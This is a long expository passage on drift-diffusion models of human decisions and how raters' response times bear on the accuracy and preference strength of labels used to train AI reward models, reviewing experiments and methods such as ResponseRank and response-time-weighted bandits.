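For a pair with drift rate v, someone who answers when the accumulated evidence reaches the threshold b(t) has odds of exp(2v b(t)) of being right, so the odds fall as the threshold falls. Fudenberg and colleagues prove that, for a given pair, accuracy declines with response time exactly when the threshold falls, and stays constant when the threshold is constant.

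This is compatible with the speed–accuracy function, in which accuracy rises with time, because that curve comes from answers given at times the experimenter sets. When people choose their own time, they answer early if the evidence happens to be strong. Fudenberg and colleagues cite older experiments in which slower answers were less accurate under normal conditions but more accurate when people had incentives for speed.

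A fixed threshold can produce the same decline if drift rates vary between items, as in Ratcliff's account of slow errors. Raters answer easy items early, so the late answers come mostly from hard ones. The table shows the model's accuracy for answers given at four times. The fixed threshold is 10, and the falling one starts at 20 and follows the formula above. "One difficulty" means every pair has a drift rate of 0.1, and "mixed" means drift rates follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1.

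| Time of answer | Fixed, one difficulty | Falling, one difficulty | Fixed, mixed | Falling, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 88% | 96% | 81% | 91% |
| 100 s | 88% | 88% | 76% | 76% |
| 300 s | 88% | 73% | 69% | 60% |
| 600 s | 88% | 64% | 65% | 54% |

A decline in accuracy is weak evidence for a falling threshold, because variation in the drift rate can also cause it. Comparing only items of the same nominal difficulty helps, but the drift rate can still vary among them, for instance because attention wanders. The slowest response times are more informative, because a falling threshold cuts long decisions short and so reduces the number of very slow answers.

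Brain recordings can also help test whether drift varies from trial to trial. O'Connell, Shadlen and colleagues (2018), in *Bridging Neural and Computational Viewpoints on Perceptual Decision-Making*, argue that if it does, the activity of the neurons that supply the evidence should fluctuate slowly enough to favour one answer for a whole trial. In the area of the monkey brain that responds to motion, the fluctuations last less than about a tenth of a second. This counts against the most obvious source of variable drift, but drift could still vary if the brain gives the same evidence more weight on some trials than on others.

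### Urgency signals and urgency gating

An urgency signal is a growing push to answer that does not depend on the evidence. Suppose the brain keeps a running total of the evidence for each of two answers and adds the same urgency u(t) to both. An answer with total x wins when x + u(t) reaches the threshold b, that is, when x reaches b − u(t). Choices and response times are therefore the same as under a threshold that falls by u(t), so researchers cannot distinguish the two from behaviour alone. Multiplying the totals by an urgency signal has the same effect as dividing the threshold by it.

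Neural recordings can distinguish a falling threshold from a fixed threshold plus urgency. O'Connell and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hanks and colleagues recorded from a region of the monkey brain where activity builds up before an eye movement. Activity for both possible answers contained a component that grew with time regardless of the evidence, and this component grew faster under pressure for speed. Just before the response, activity reached about the same level in every condition, which fits a fixed threshold plus urgency. Drugowitsch and colleagues had predicted that urgency would not depend on a trial's difficulty, and the recordings they analysed were consistent with that prediction.

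Urgency gating is a more radical theory in which people barely accumulate evidence. They respond mostly to what they have just seen, and growing urgency multiplies that recent evidence until it triggers an answer. *A method, framework, and tutorial for efficiently simulating models of decision-making* describes a version in which evidence fades with a time constant of less than a quarter of a second. At 240 words a minute, a reader covers one word in a quarter of a second, so this version could not describe anyone who weighs the first paragraph of an answer against the last.

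Experiments can distinguish gating from accumulation by changing the evidence partway through a trial. If people accumulate evidence, brief early evidence for one answer should still affect a decision made later. Cisek and colleagues found no such effect on decision times. Winkel, Keuken and colleagues found one in *Early evidence affects later decisions* (2014) and concluded that accumulation is necessary to explain response times. Evans, Hawkins and colleagues also compared the two theories directly in *The computations that support simple decision-making* (2017) and favoured the diffusion model.

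### Tests against fixed thresholds

In the broadest comparison, *Revisiting the evidence for collapsing boundaries and urgency signals in perceptual decision-making* (2015), Hawkins and colleagues fitted models with fixed thresholds, falling thresholds and urgency gating to data from humans and monkeys in several laboratories. Fixed thresholds did best in most data sets. Boehm and colleagues, who include Hawkins, report that falling thresholds were more likely after extensive practice or when the reward for a correct answer was delayed. The difference between humans and monkeys is hard to interpret because the monkeys in these experiments typically practise far more.

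O'Connell and colleagues object that the scoring disadvantaged falling thresholds. It penalised each extra parameter, and the falling-threshold models had variable drift as well as several parameters for the shape of the fall. A second comparison equalised the number of parameters by removing some that often matter for fitting response times. Hawkins and colleagues did not test the simplest option, a threshold that falls in a straight line. According to O'Connell and colleagues, a later study found that such a threshold improved the fit even when drift could vary.

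Kira and colleagues tested whether people lower their thresholds faster when slow decisions carry a greater penalty. After training, four participants each judged moving-dot displays of mixed difficulty in 40 sessions of about 234 trials. They gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for an error, and tried to maximise points per minute. After ten sessions, the researchers began cancelling some slow trials, disguising each cancellation as an ordinary failure to keep the eyes still. Response times fell by 34% on displays with no net motion but only 9% on the clearest ones.

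The researchers inferred the thresholds from response times without assuming a shape. The thresholds fell during each decision, and fell more steeply once the cancellations began. The participants earned about 99% of what the best policy would have given them. However, the sample was very small, with only four people. The model also used the same drift rate for all displays of equal strength, so some of the apparent fall could reflect variation in drift.

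In *Human decision-makers terminate evidence accumulation using flexible decision rules*, Kalburge, Dallstream and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by showing the evidence on screen. Online participants watched a pigeon wander towards one of two piles of seed and pressed a key when they thought they knew which pile it would reach. The pigeon's distance from the centre at that moment gave the threshold directly. In 60 participants who faced one level of difficulty at a time, the threshold fell only slightly as a decision went on.

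Another 60 participants faced easy and hard trials in random order. In theory, this is when people should most clearly lower their thresholds during a trial, but their thresholds fell no faster than when every trial was equally difficult. A third group was told when the quality of the evidence would change within a trial, and they tended to adjust their thresholds in the direction that earned more. People can evidently change their standards during a decision, but may not do so when they have to infer the difficulty. Kira's participants did, and the difference could be due to practice or to the small rewards for fine-tuning in the pigeon task.

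The results for deadlines are also mixed. Karşılar and colleagues gave ten people 0.8 or 1 second to judge moving dots, with no reward for late answers. Accuracy declined only slightly near the deadline, whereas under the best policy it would fall to chance. Ratcliff's model with a fixed threshold explained the decline, and people who judged time poorly did not start lowering their thresholds earlier. The participants seem to have prepared for the deadline by being less careful from the start. Among answers given within 0.8 seconds, accuracy was 96% in the original sessions without a deadline and 90% with either deadline. Karşılar and colleagues suggest that such decisions are too short for people to adjust along the way. A rater with several minutes would have time to adjust.

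By contrast, Ritz, Frömer and Shenhav (2026), in *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice*, found strong support for falling thresholds in 22 people who had 0.75 seconds to choose between pairs of symbols worth money. A model with a fixed threshold predicted far too many slow answers, and adding variable drift did not fix this. Their scoring method tended to favour falling thresholds even in simulated data that had none, but this bias was only about a tenth of the difference they found. These participants had two reasons to lower their thresholds, the deadline and the varying difficulty of the choices, whereas every display in the experiment by Karşılar and colleagues had the same strength.

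Ritz and colleagues also show that assuming fixed thresholds led the original analysis of these data to the wrong conclusion, that people deliberately became less cautious on hard choices. Hard choices take longer, so people make them when a falling threshold is already low. Fitting fixed thresholds to a project's raters could likewise make them seem careless with difficult pairs.

*Testing Optimal Timing in Value-Linked Decision Making* (Bhui, 2019) reports the experiment closest to rating. Participants saw some dots moving left and others moving right, chose a direction, and earned money in proportion to the number of dots moving that way. A hard choice therefore had little at stake, as when a rater compares two similar answers. Decisions took about four seconds on average and up to 28. A falling threshold fitted 21 of the 23 participants better than a fixed one, and the approximation by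 Fudenberg and colleagues fitted best for 16. Accuracy was about one percentage point lower for each additional second a decision took.

All of Bhui's models matched the average times and accuracy, but those with falling thresholds fit better because they predicted fewer very slow answers, in line with the data. To keep the models simple, Bhui did not let drift vary randomly between trials of equal difficulty. *Basal ganglia components have distinct computational roles in decision-making dynamics under conflict* tested that alternative in a different task, and falling thresholds again predicted the slow answers better.

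The case for falling thresholds is strongest when people have practised, face a deadline or choose between options of similar value. Raters may meet all three conditions, but none of these experiments involved decisions that lasted minutes.

### Becoming less careful over a session

A rater who grows tired or impatient may also lower the threshold from one item to the next while keeping it constant within each decision. In the pooled data, slow answers are then more accurate than fast ones, whereas a threshold that falls within each decision makes them less accurate. Suppose a rater judges pairs with a drift rate of 0.1, using a threshold of 10 in the first half of a shift and 5 in the second. Accuracy drops from 88% to 73%, and the average decision time from 76 to 23 seconds, so most of the slow answers come from the more accurate first half.

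If a rater's threshold falls both during a long decision and over the session, the two effects can partly cancel, and response times may appear unrelated to accuracy. Pooling cautious and hasty raters creates the same problem. A project can avoid it by comparing fast and slow answers from the same rater at a similar point in the session.

Whole thresholds can also move quickly in response to events. Three of Kira's four participants sped up markedly in the first session with cancellations, after only nine to 12 cancelled trials. They answered faster immediately after a cancelled trial, then gradually slowed down. When the cancellations ended for good, three participants became more cautious, but not quite as cautious as at the beginning. A rater warned about slow work might similarly stay hasty after the pressure has gone.

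### Several minutes into two similar answers

In the table's mixed queue, a rater with a falling threshold picks the better answer 91% of the time when choosing after 30 seconds, 60% after five minutes, and 54% after ten. Even a rater who never lowers the threshold is right only 69% of the time at five minutes. That rater's accuracy on any given pair does not fall with time, but the pairs still undecided by then are mostly the hardest to tell apart. The rater with a falling threshold is also left with hard pairs, and accepts weaker evidence on each.

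When raters must choose between two responses, quick and slow decisions produce the same kind of label. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a 91% probability of preferring one response corresponds to a reward difference of 2.3, and a 60% probability to a difference of 0.4. A single label records only which response was chosen, so a weak preference looks the same as a strong one. Many labels on the same pair would reveal how evenly raters split. An option such as "about the same" would let raters report a tie, but would also give them a reason to stop sooner.

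When two answers are about equally good, choosing at random does little harm beyond adding noise. But two answers can also look equal because the rater has not yet reached the difference. Suppose the two mortgage answers were identical except for the early-repayment penalty near the end. After two minutes the evidence would favor neither answer, and a rater who concluded that they were equally good might choose at random just before reaching the sentence about the penalty. The argument for a falling threshold assumes that evidence arrives at a steady rate from the start. In this example it does not, so a long wait is evidence only about the text the rater has already read.

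## Fast errors, slow errors and confidence

In the simplest drift-diffusion model, errors on pairs of equal difficulty take as long on average as correct answers, but this is rarely true in real data. Errors tend to be slower than correct answers when a task is hard and people aim for accuracy, and faster when it is easy and they hurry.

People who filter labels by response time need to know which pattern their raters follow. Dropping the fastest labels helps if errors are mostly fast, but removes some of the best labels if errors are mostly slow.

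### Starting points and drift rates that vary

Ratcliff and Rouder explained both patterns by letting the starting point and the drift rate vary from one decision to the next.

A varying starting point produces fast errors. Suppose the earlier rater, with a drift rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, starts 5 units nearer to the longer answer. If length is unrelated to quality, this head start favors the worse answer on half the pairs. The rater makes 92% of the errors on those pairs, because the wrong threshold is only 5 units away. Errors therefore take 46 seconds on average, while correct answers take 65. In Ratcliff and Rouder's version, the starting point changes at random, as it might for a rater who is swayed by whichever side won the last few pairs.

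When the drift rate varies between pairs, errors tend to be slower than correct answers. Suppose half the pairs in a queue are easy, with a drift rate of 0.2, and half are hard, with a drift rate of 0.05. With a threshold of 10, the rater gets 98% of the easy pairs right, taking 48 seconds on average, and 73% of the hard pairs right, taking 92 seconds. Within each group, errors and correct answers take equally long. But 94% of the errors come from hard pairs, compared with 43% of the correct answers, so across the whole queue errors average 90 seconds and correct answers 67.

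One person can make both fast and slow errors. When Ratcliff and Rouder asked for accuracy in their brightness task, one student's correct answers to the clearest displays took about 450 milliseconds, while the rare errors took 350 to 400. On harder displays, correct answers took 750 to 850 milliseconds and errors took 900 to 1,000. The model reproduces this crossover because a clear display rarely has a drift rate low enough to cause an error, so most errors on clear displays come from starting points close to the wrong response boundary.

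The researchers doubted that the model would extend to much longer decisions. They suggested that people then make several attempts, because the first produces no answer or leaves them too unsure to give one. Each attempt, they suggested, may use different information or a different standard. This seems to describe a rater who finishes both texts, can't decide and starts rereading. Slow answers would still come mostly from hard pairs, but the formulas for a single continuous decision would predict the wrong times.

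### Whether drift explains slow errors

Critics object that random variation in drift rate is an ad hoc addition, since nothing in the model explains why drift varies. There is some independent evidence that it does vary. Sun, Feuerriegel and Osth (2026), in *Can Systematic Drift Rate Variability Replace Random Variability*, describe earlier work in which people saw the same displays twice, far apart, and did not perform identically both times. In another experiment, Starns varied how much the number of asterisks differed between displays, and the fitted variation in drift rose and fell with it.

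Sun and colleagues tried to replace the random variation in drift rate with measured causes, using data from 132 people who judged whether they had studied a word earlier in the session. People recognised a studied word 253 milliseconds faster on average than they missed one, but right and wrong answers to new words did not differ reliably in speed. The researchers predicted the drift rate on each trial from brain recordings and from factors that affect memory, such as how common the word was. This method accounted for the variation well in simulated data, where varying drift was the only source of slow errors. In the real data, the measured causes explained a good deal of the drift, but the model still needed almost as much random variation as before.

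Sun and colleagues conclude that something else also produces slow errors. Candidates include thresholds that fall during a decision and noise that grows with time. Tillman and colleagues showed that a race between separate totals can also produce slow errors, but Sun and colleagues note that the predicted effect is small.

O'Connell and colleagues point out that slow errors in a group of patients could reflect either wandering attention or impulsively settling for less evidence, which would call for different treatments. Likewise, a rater whose attention wanders might need shorter sessions, while one who gives up on long decisions might need a reason to persist.

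### Guesses and misleading first impressions

Some fast errors are guesses made without weighing the evidence. Suppose a rater with a drift rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10 guesses on one pair in ten, after two seconds. Half the guesses are wrong, and these wrong guesses make up nearly a third of the rater's errors. With the guesses included, errors average 53 seconds and correct answers 72.

In laboratory tasks it is hard to tell guesses from quick decisions, because both take a fraction of a second. Analysts usually discard answers faster than some cut-off. *Vision for the blind* (2020), which fitted the diffusion model to the data from Dutilh and colleagues' blind test, raised its cut-off from 200 to 280 milliseconds, mainly to improve the model's fit to fast errors. Guesses should be much easier to identify when the texts are long. For the rater above, the model predicts that about one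 considered decision in 40,000 would end within five seconds, and nobody can read two 600-word answers in that time.

Fast errors can also arise when the first evidence points the wrong way, which psychologists study with conflict tasks. *The common factor of executive functions measures nothing but speed of information* (Löffler, Frischkorn and colleagues, 2024) describes one such task, the arrow flanker task, in which people report the direction of a central arrow. People respond more slowly and make more errors when the arrows around it point the other way than when dashes surround it. In the shrinking spotlight model, one of the diffusion models built for such tasks, attention starts wide and narrows onto the central arrow, so someone who answers early relies partly on the surrounding arrows.

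The two mortgage answers could mislead a rater in a similar way. Suppose that Answer A's confident opening produces a drift of 0.1 towards A for the first 30 seconds, and that what follows produces an equal drift towards Answer B, which is better. Raters with a threshold of 5 make about three quarters of their choices in those first 30 seconds, and 27% of these are right, compared with 65% of later choices. The faster choices are more often wrong even though no rater guessed or favoured A beforehand.

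### Patterns that the standard model could not fit

In *Qualitative speed-accuracy tradeoff effects that cannot be explained by the diffusion model*, Rafiei and Rahnev (2021) tested the two standard remedies over an unusually wide range of speeds. Twenty people each made 5,000 judgements about which way a striped patch was tilted. The patches appeared for 33 milliseconds at five levels of contrast, and different penalties for slow answers created five levels of speed pressure. The main analysis left out five people who answered too slowly under the most extreme pressure, but including them gave very similar results.

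Under extreme pressure, people performed barely above chance, and errors were only 13 milliseconds faster than correct answers. Under strong but not extreme pressure, errors were 38 milliseconds faster. With no pressure, errors were 51 milliseconds slower.

The researchers fitted a model in which pressure could change only the threshold and contrast could change only the drift rate. The model did not reproduce the reversal from fast to slow errors. Simulations showed that this was because popular software keeps the variation in starting point proportional to the threshold, so changing the threshold can widen or narrow the gap in speed between errors and correct answers but cannot reverse it. A fixed amount of variation can reverse the gap, but it makes some decisions start beyond a very low threshold, and the fit was still poor.

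The model also failed to match the shape of the response time distribution. Relative to their average, the times varied least under medium pressure, and their slow tail was least pronounced under strong pressure. Leaving out the extreme condition fixed only the tail mismatch.

When Rafiei and Rahnev fitted each condition separately, speed pressure affected the drift rate slightly more than the threshold and also changed the non-decision time. The effect on drift rate adds to the evidence from Rae and colleagues that hurry lowers measured ability, so a project should not compare one rater's hurried sessions with another's relaxed ones. However, the separate fits do not show that every change was needed to explain the data. The patches also disappeared almost at once, while the model assumes that evidence keeps arriving.

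The researchers suspect that people under pressure set themselves a deadline that varies from trial to trial. A strict deadline makes an answer both faster and less accurate, so errors are faster on average than correct answers. Varying caution has the same effect on the earlier rater whose threshold drops halfway through a shift. That rater's errors take 39 seconds on average, while correct answers take 52.

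### What makes a person feel sure

Confidence is a person's sense, before any feedback, of how likely their answer is to be right. The simple diffusion model has trouble explaining it because a decision always ends when the total evidence reaches a threshold, so the total is the same for a sure answer as for a hesitant one.

In 1979, Vickers proposed that confidence depends on the balance of evidence, the gap between the winning and losing totals in a race model. If the winning total reaches a threshold of 10, the rater feels surer when the losing total is 2 than when it is 9. The losing total has usually had little time to grow in a quick decision, so raters tend to feel surer of quick answers.

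Elapsed time is itself a useful cue to whether a decision is right. In the queue of easy and hard pairs, the rater is right on 91% of the decisions that end at 20 seconds and 77% of those that end at 150 seconds, although the accumulated evidence is at the same threshold in both cases. The rater should therefore be less confident after a long decision.

Kiani, Corthell and Shadlen (2014), in *Choice Certainty Is Informed by Both Evidence and Decision Time*, tested whether people use decision time to judge how confident they are. Six observers judged whether dots were moving up or down, then looked at one of two bars. The bar they looked at showed their choice, and the point where their gaze landed showed their confidence, so they could not reconsider between the two reports. When the motion was equally strong, observers were less confident in slower answers. They were also more confident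 in their fast errors than in their slow ones.

That correlation could arise because slow decisions rest on worse evidence. To separate the effects of time and evidence, the researchers briefly ran the motion backwards in half of the weakest displays, which roughly cancelled what the observers had just seen. Five observers took 223 milliseconds longer on average, with no detectable change in accuracy, and their confidence fell by about as much as the extra time would predict. A slight drop in accuracy may have gone undetected, but in four of the five, confidence fell by more than such a drop could explain. Kiani and colleagues say it is unclear whether the finding extends to complex decisions over longer periods.

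### Evidence after the choice

People can also reconsider after answering. In 2010, Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed a two-stage model in which evidence keeps building after the choice, and confidence depends on the total a little later. Suppose a rater with a drift rate of 0.1 chooses at a threshold of 10 and keeps considering the pair for another 100 seconds. On average, the evidence for the choice grows to 20 if it was right and falls to zero if it was wrong. By then, the total favors the other option for half of the wrong choices but only 2% of the right ones.

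Several experiments support this idea. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (2012) describes one by Resulaj and colleagues, in which people reported the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards a target. They sometimes changed course on the way, more often from the wrong target to the right one than the reverse. *Post choice information integration* (2015) reports three experiments in which changing what people could see after their choice affected how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence* (2025), models that included evidence after the choice fitted better for 13 of 15 patients, whose confidence seemed to reflect the evidence as it stood about 0.3 seconds later.

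Evidence after the choice may not be the whole explanation. Hellmann (2023) compared the two-stage model with several race models in two experiments. The only model that fit the data acceptably added a separate estimate of how clear the display was. The software package *dynConfiR* (2026) includes this model and the two-stage model, as well as a more general one in which elapsed time directly lowers confidence.

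These experiments used moving dots and similar displays, not text, but they suggest that how a project asks raters for their confidence will affect what they report. A rater who reports confidence together with the choice can use only the evidence gathered so far, while one who reports it afterwards, with both texts still on the screen, may notice a mistake. The project should let that rater change the choice.

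### When a quick answer feels too sure

Speed is a good sign that a pair was easy only if the rater's caution stays the same. Rater C is quick because of a low threshold, and will be too confident if C takes this speed as a sign that the pairs are easy. An irrelevant delay can have the opposite effect. A rater who loses a minute to a slow page might feel less sure of a sound judgement, much as Kiani's observers did after the reversed motion.

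Better options can also raise confidence without making choices more reliable. *Decision makers consider all options in choice triplets* (2025) studied choices among three options. When the best option was further ahead of the next, people chose faster, more confidently and more consistently with their own valuations. When all three options were better, people were again faster and more confident, but not reliably more consistent. A race model predicts this extra speed. Raters may likewise choose quickly and confidently between two excellent AI answers without their choices being any more repeatable.

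High confidence also doesn't rule out an error caused by misleading evidence. Raters who choose Answer A because of its opening have seen little that favours B, so they should feel sure whether their confidence comes from the balance of evidence or from the time cue. They might become less sure if they read on and reached the wrong penalty, but they have little reason to continue once they have chosen.

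### What a fast or slow label is worth

Some projects might clean their data with a simple rule, such as discarding the fastest tenth of labels. The table applies this rule to three of the examples above.

| Why response times differ | Accuracy of all labels | Accuracy of fastest tenth | Accuracy after discarding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the pairs are easy and half are hard | 86% | 91% | 85% |
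| The rater has a head start towards the longer answer | 81% | 73% | 81% |
| The rater guesses on one pair in ten | 84% | 50% | 88% |

The rule works well against guesses because, in this example, they make up almost all of the fastest tenth. It barely helps with the head start. In the queue of easy and hard pairs, it discards labels that are more accurate than average. The least accurate labels there are the slowest tenth, which are right 75% of the time, but discarding them would mostly remove hard pairs from the data, so a reward model would learn less about close comparisons. Slow labels may also carry information about how strongly the rater prefers one answer.

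Applying one cut-off to all raters causes a further problem. Rater A and Rater B are equally accurate, but A takes a quarter of the time. If each supplied half the labels, discarding the fastest tenth would remove about a fifth of A's work and almost none of B's. The discarded labels would be as accurate as the rest, and the project would lose work from the more able rater.

A safer rule bases the cut-off on how fast a person can physically read the answers. For two long answers, a choice within five seconds is almost certainly a guess, or at best a reaction to the layout and the first few words. Above that limit, the project can check accuracy on pairs where the better answer is known. If 20 of these pairs fall in the fastest tenth, a rater who guessed would get about ten right, while one who was quick because the pairs were easy would get about 18 right. That takes about 200 checked labels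 in all, which is a lot for one rater but not for a whole project. Before pooling raters, the project should sort each rater's choices by speed relative to that rater's usual pace.

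## Response time as a measure of preference strength

A slow label can be worth keeping because a long decision may indicate a weak preference. The label itself records only which answer the rater preferred, not how strongly. If every rater prefers Answer B to both Answer A and Answer C on the mortgage question, their choices do not show whether A or C is worse.

Developers often need to know preference strength, meaning how much better a rater finds one option than the other. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim et al., 2025) gives the example of an AI system choosing between a safe action with mediocre results and a risky one that usually does better but is occasionally catastrophic. The right choice depends on how much people prefer the good result to the mediocre one. Many labels on the same pair would help, but in large datasets each comparison usually gets only one. Several research groups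 have therefore tried to estimate preference strength from response times.

### Dividing the choice by the time

In the drift-diffusion model, preference strength is the size of the drift rate v. Suppose a choice z counts as +1 for Answer A and −1 for Answer B. The rater's total at the moment of choosing is b times z, and its average is v times the mean decision time, as in the earlier derivation of that time. It follows that

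mean choice / mean decision time = v/b.

With a drift rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, a rater chooses A 88% of the time and B 12%, so the mean choice is 0.76 if A is coded as 1 and B as −1. The mean decision time is 76 seconds. Dividing the mean choice by the mean decision time gives 0.01, which equals the drift rate divided by the threshold.

Choices alone give a different combination of the same two quantities, the reward difference 2bv.

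| Drift rate v | Threshold b | Chooses A | Mean decision time | From choices: 2bv | From choices and times: v/b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 73% | 23 s | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 76 s | 2 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 98% | 193 s | 4 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 98% | 48 s | 4 | 0.02 |

The first three raters have the same preference, but the most careful of them appears to have the strongest when measured by choices alone, and the hastiest does when measured by the ratio. Multiplying the two measures gives 2v², which doesn't depend on the threshold, but this requires many judgements of the same pair at the same level of caution.

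Response time adds the most information about preference strength when preferences are strong. With a threshold of 10, doubling the drift rate from 0.2 to 0.4 raises the share choosing A from 98% to 99.97%, a change that would take thousands of labels to measure reliably. The same doubling cuts the mean decision time from 48 seconds to 25. When preferences are weak, the share choosing A is more informative than response time. Doubling the drift rate from 0.01 to 0.02 raises the share from 55% to 60% but shortens decisions by only 1%.

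### Evidence from choices about money

Economists tested the link between response time and preference strength before anyone applied it to AI. In *Revealed strength of preference*, Konovalov and Krajbich (2019) give the example of Anne and Bob, who both turn down $25 today for $40 in two weeks. Anne takes five seconds to decide and Bob takes ten. Anne is probably more patient, since the choice seems to have been easier for her. With a second question, response times can even indicate patience without data on the choices themselves. If the later payment rises to $50, a patient person should decide faster than before and an impatient one more slowly.

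"Revealed strength of preference: Inference from response times" analysed data from 100 people choosing whether to gamble, 41 choosing between money now and money later, and 30 dividing money between themselves and a stranger. In all three tasks, people took longest when their other choices implied that the two options were worth about the same to them. Response times could be used to rank people by their preferences even on questions where nearly everyone chose the same option. People were also more likely to reverse a slow choice when they saw the same problem again, which supports treating a slow response as a sign of weak preference.

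Konovalov and Krajbich warn that a person who chooses faster than another might simply be younger or use a quicker rule of thumb, rather than have a stronger preference. Reading time was nearly constant in their tasks, though, because each problem consisted of a few numbers. *Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2021) also uses response times to infer the order of people's preferences when their choices are noisy.

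### Learning rewards from choices and times

In *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built the identity into a bandit algorithm, which decides what to ask next and tries to find a person's favourite option within a limited total time. For each question, their method divides the average choice by the average decision time. It then fits a linear regression to these ratios, assuming that an option's value is a weighted sum of its features.

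With enough repetitions of each question, the estimates converge on the true weights divided by the threshold. If a person asked a single question many times picks the preferred option 73% of the time, the formulas of Li and colleagues imply that each choice with its response time is worth at least 1.2 choices without response times. The minimum rises to 1.8 at 88% and 6.8 at 98%. In simulations based on three datasets of human choices, none of them about AI text, using response times made the algorithm significantly less likely to recommend the wrong option.

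Most AI preference data lack those repetitions. Dividing each choice by its response time and then averaging does not work, because very quick decisions dominate the average. For the rater with a drift rate of 0.1 and a threshold of 10, this method gives about 0.017 instead of 0.01.

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, deal with single labels by training one model to predict the mean decision time for each pair and another to predict the reward. Errors in the predicted times would normally pass straight into the rewards. To limit this, they start with a rough first guess s₀ of the ratio v/b and choose the final estimate s to minimise the average of

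(z − (t − t̂)s₀ − s t̂)²,

where t is the observed decision time and t̂ the predicted mean for that pair. The middle term corrects for the gap between them.

Suppose the true ratio is 0.01 and the true mean time is 76 seconds, but the model predicts 60 seconds. Without the correction, the estimate would be 0.76/60, or 0.0127, about 27% too high. With a first guess of 0.012, the correction brings it to 0.0095, about 5% too low. The remaining error is proportional to the product of the errors in the predicted time and the first guess, so it is small even when both of those errors are moderate. Sawarni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the final estimate improves with more data as fast as if the true mean times were known.

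All the choices and response times were simulated, including those for real pairs of AI-generated images, where a scoring model stood in for people. In one simulation, as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2.5 in the paper's units, the mean squared error of the choice-only method grew from 13.1 to 20.2, presumably because more careful simulated raters were closer to unanimous. The error of the new method stayed between 9.3 and 10.1.

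The paper also states that misjudging the non-decision time has only a second-order effect, but the correction cannot ensure this when the observed and predicted times are wrong by the same amount. If a project overlooks 12 seconds of non-decision time, both times rise from 76 to 88 seconds on average, the gap between them stays at zero, and the estimate falls by 14%. For a strong preference, with a drift rate of 0.2 and a mean decision time of 48 seconds, the estimate would fall by 20%. Li and colleagues report that not knowing the non-decision time made a negligible difference in their simulations, but they assumed that it was the same for every question, and finding someone's favourite option only requires ranking the options correctly.

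### Raters who want different things

When raters disagree, the majority vote can favour one answer while the average preference favours the other. Suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer Answer A, with a drift rate of 0.05, and 30% strongly prefer Answer B, with a drift rate of 0.2. At a threshold of 10, A wins 52% of the votes, although the average drift is 0.025 towards B. Dividing the pooled mean choice by the pooled mean time would not fix this, because the result always has the same sign as the vote.

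Echenique and colleagues solve this by weighting each choice by its response time, using a formula whose average exactly equals the average drift. At a threshold of 10, a choice has a weight of 0.40 if made after 20 seconds, 0.10 after 50 seconds and about 0.016 after 100 seconds. Supporters of B decide in 48 seconds on average and supporters of A in 92, so the minority who prefer B outweigh the majority who prefer A. The weights depend on the threshold, which they estimate mainly from the quickest answers, because very quick answers are rare when the threshold is high. The estimate converges on the true average drift even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice.

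The method beat choice-only estimates on simulated data and on 13,793 real choices between money now and money later, made by 98 people. The gain on the real choices was small. With 5,000 of them, the method estimated the direction of the average preference to within about 4 degrees of the target, while the choice-only estimate stayed 6 to 7 degrees away.

Averaging drift rates across raters gives extra influence to more able raters, because the drift rate partly reflects ability. Some projects might want that, but it differs from counting everyone's preferences equally.

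Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, try to predict a new person's choices from a few examples, without retraining the model. They prove that a simplified one-layer transformer cannot do this for every possible person from choices alone, however many examples it sees. The probability of choosing the preferred option levels off as the preference grows stronger, and this transformer can only apply a fixed linear rule to the average of the choices. The limit is specific to that architecture, since ordinary logistic regression can recover the same preferences from enough choices.

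With response times, the transformer can use the ratio of choice to time, which is linear in the preference. The guarantee requires averages over many raters who share the same preferences, which is a demanding condition for a method meant to adapt to individuals. On simulated data, adding response times raised GPT-2's accuracy for unfamiliar kinds of people from 69% to 88%, but accuracy for familiar kinds fell from 93% to 91%. The human test used 42 people's choices between pairs of foods, and accuracy for unfamiliar people rose from 63% to 71% with 16 examples.

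### Ranking times within comparable groups

The methods described so far use response times in seconds. Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of the times within groups of labels that they consider comparable, such as those from one rater. They rank the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest and train the reward model to give larger reward differences to the faster ones. A rater's ten-minute break then only moves one comparison to the bottom of one ranking.

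The model predicts a strength for each comparison, equal to the reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. In the formula for a ranking, each comparison takes first place with a probability proportional to the exponential of its strength, and later places are filled in the same way from the remaining comparisons. A dummy entry with a strength of zero is always ranked last, which penalises the model for giving a rejected answer a higher reward than the chosen one.

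For example, suppose the model predicts strengths of 2 and 1 for two comparisons. The training penalty is 0.72 if the rater made the first choice faster and 1.53 if the rater made the second faster. For a comparison in a group of its own, the penalty is the same as in the Bradley–Terry model, so a project can mix labels with and without response times.

On simulated choices and response times, the method needed only 61–83% of the data to match a Bradley–Terry model. It helped much more when response times closely followed preference strength. With all the data, accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.1% when response time was an exact function of preference strength within each group, but only from 76.3% to 77.7% when a drift-diffusion model generated the times.

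Grouping proved essential because the simulated groups differed in speed. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked all the drift-diffusion times together, accuracy fell to 69.9%, well below what choices alone achieved. (The main text describes the ungrouped version as slightly above the baseline, but the detailed results contradict this.)

The researchers also tested the method on real response times from people reading AI text. They used the MultiPref dataset, which, unlike most preference datasets, includes response times. It contains four judgements on each of 10,461 pairs of answers, made by 227 raters. The researchers grouped the times by rater and into eight bands of text length, and ranked them two at a time. They then scored the resulting reward models on RewardBench 2, which tests reward models on new material. The average score was 47.2 with the real times, 47.7 with random rankings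 and 52.6 with an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.

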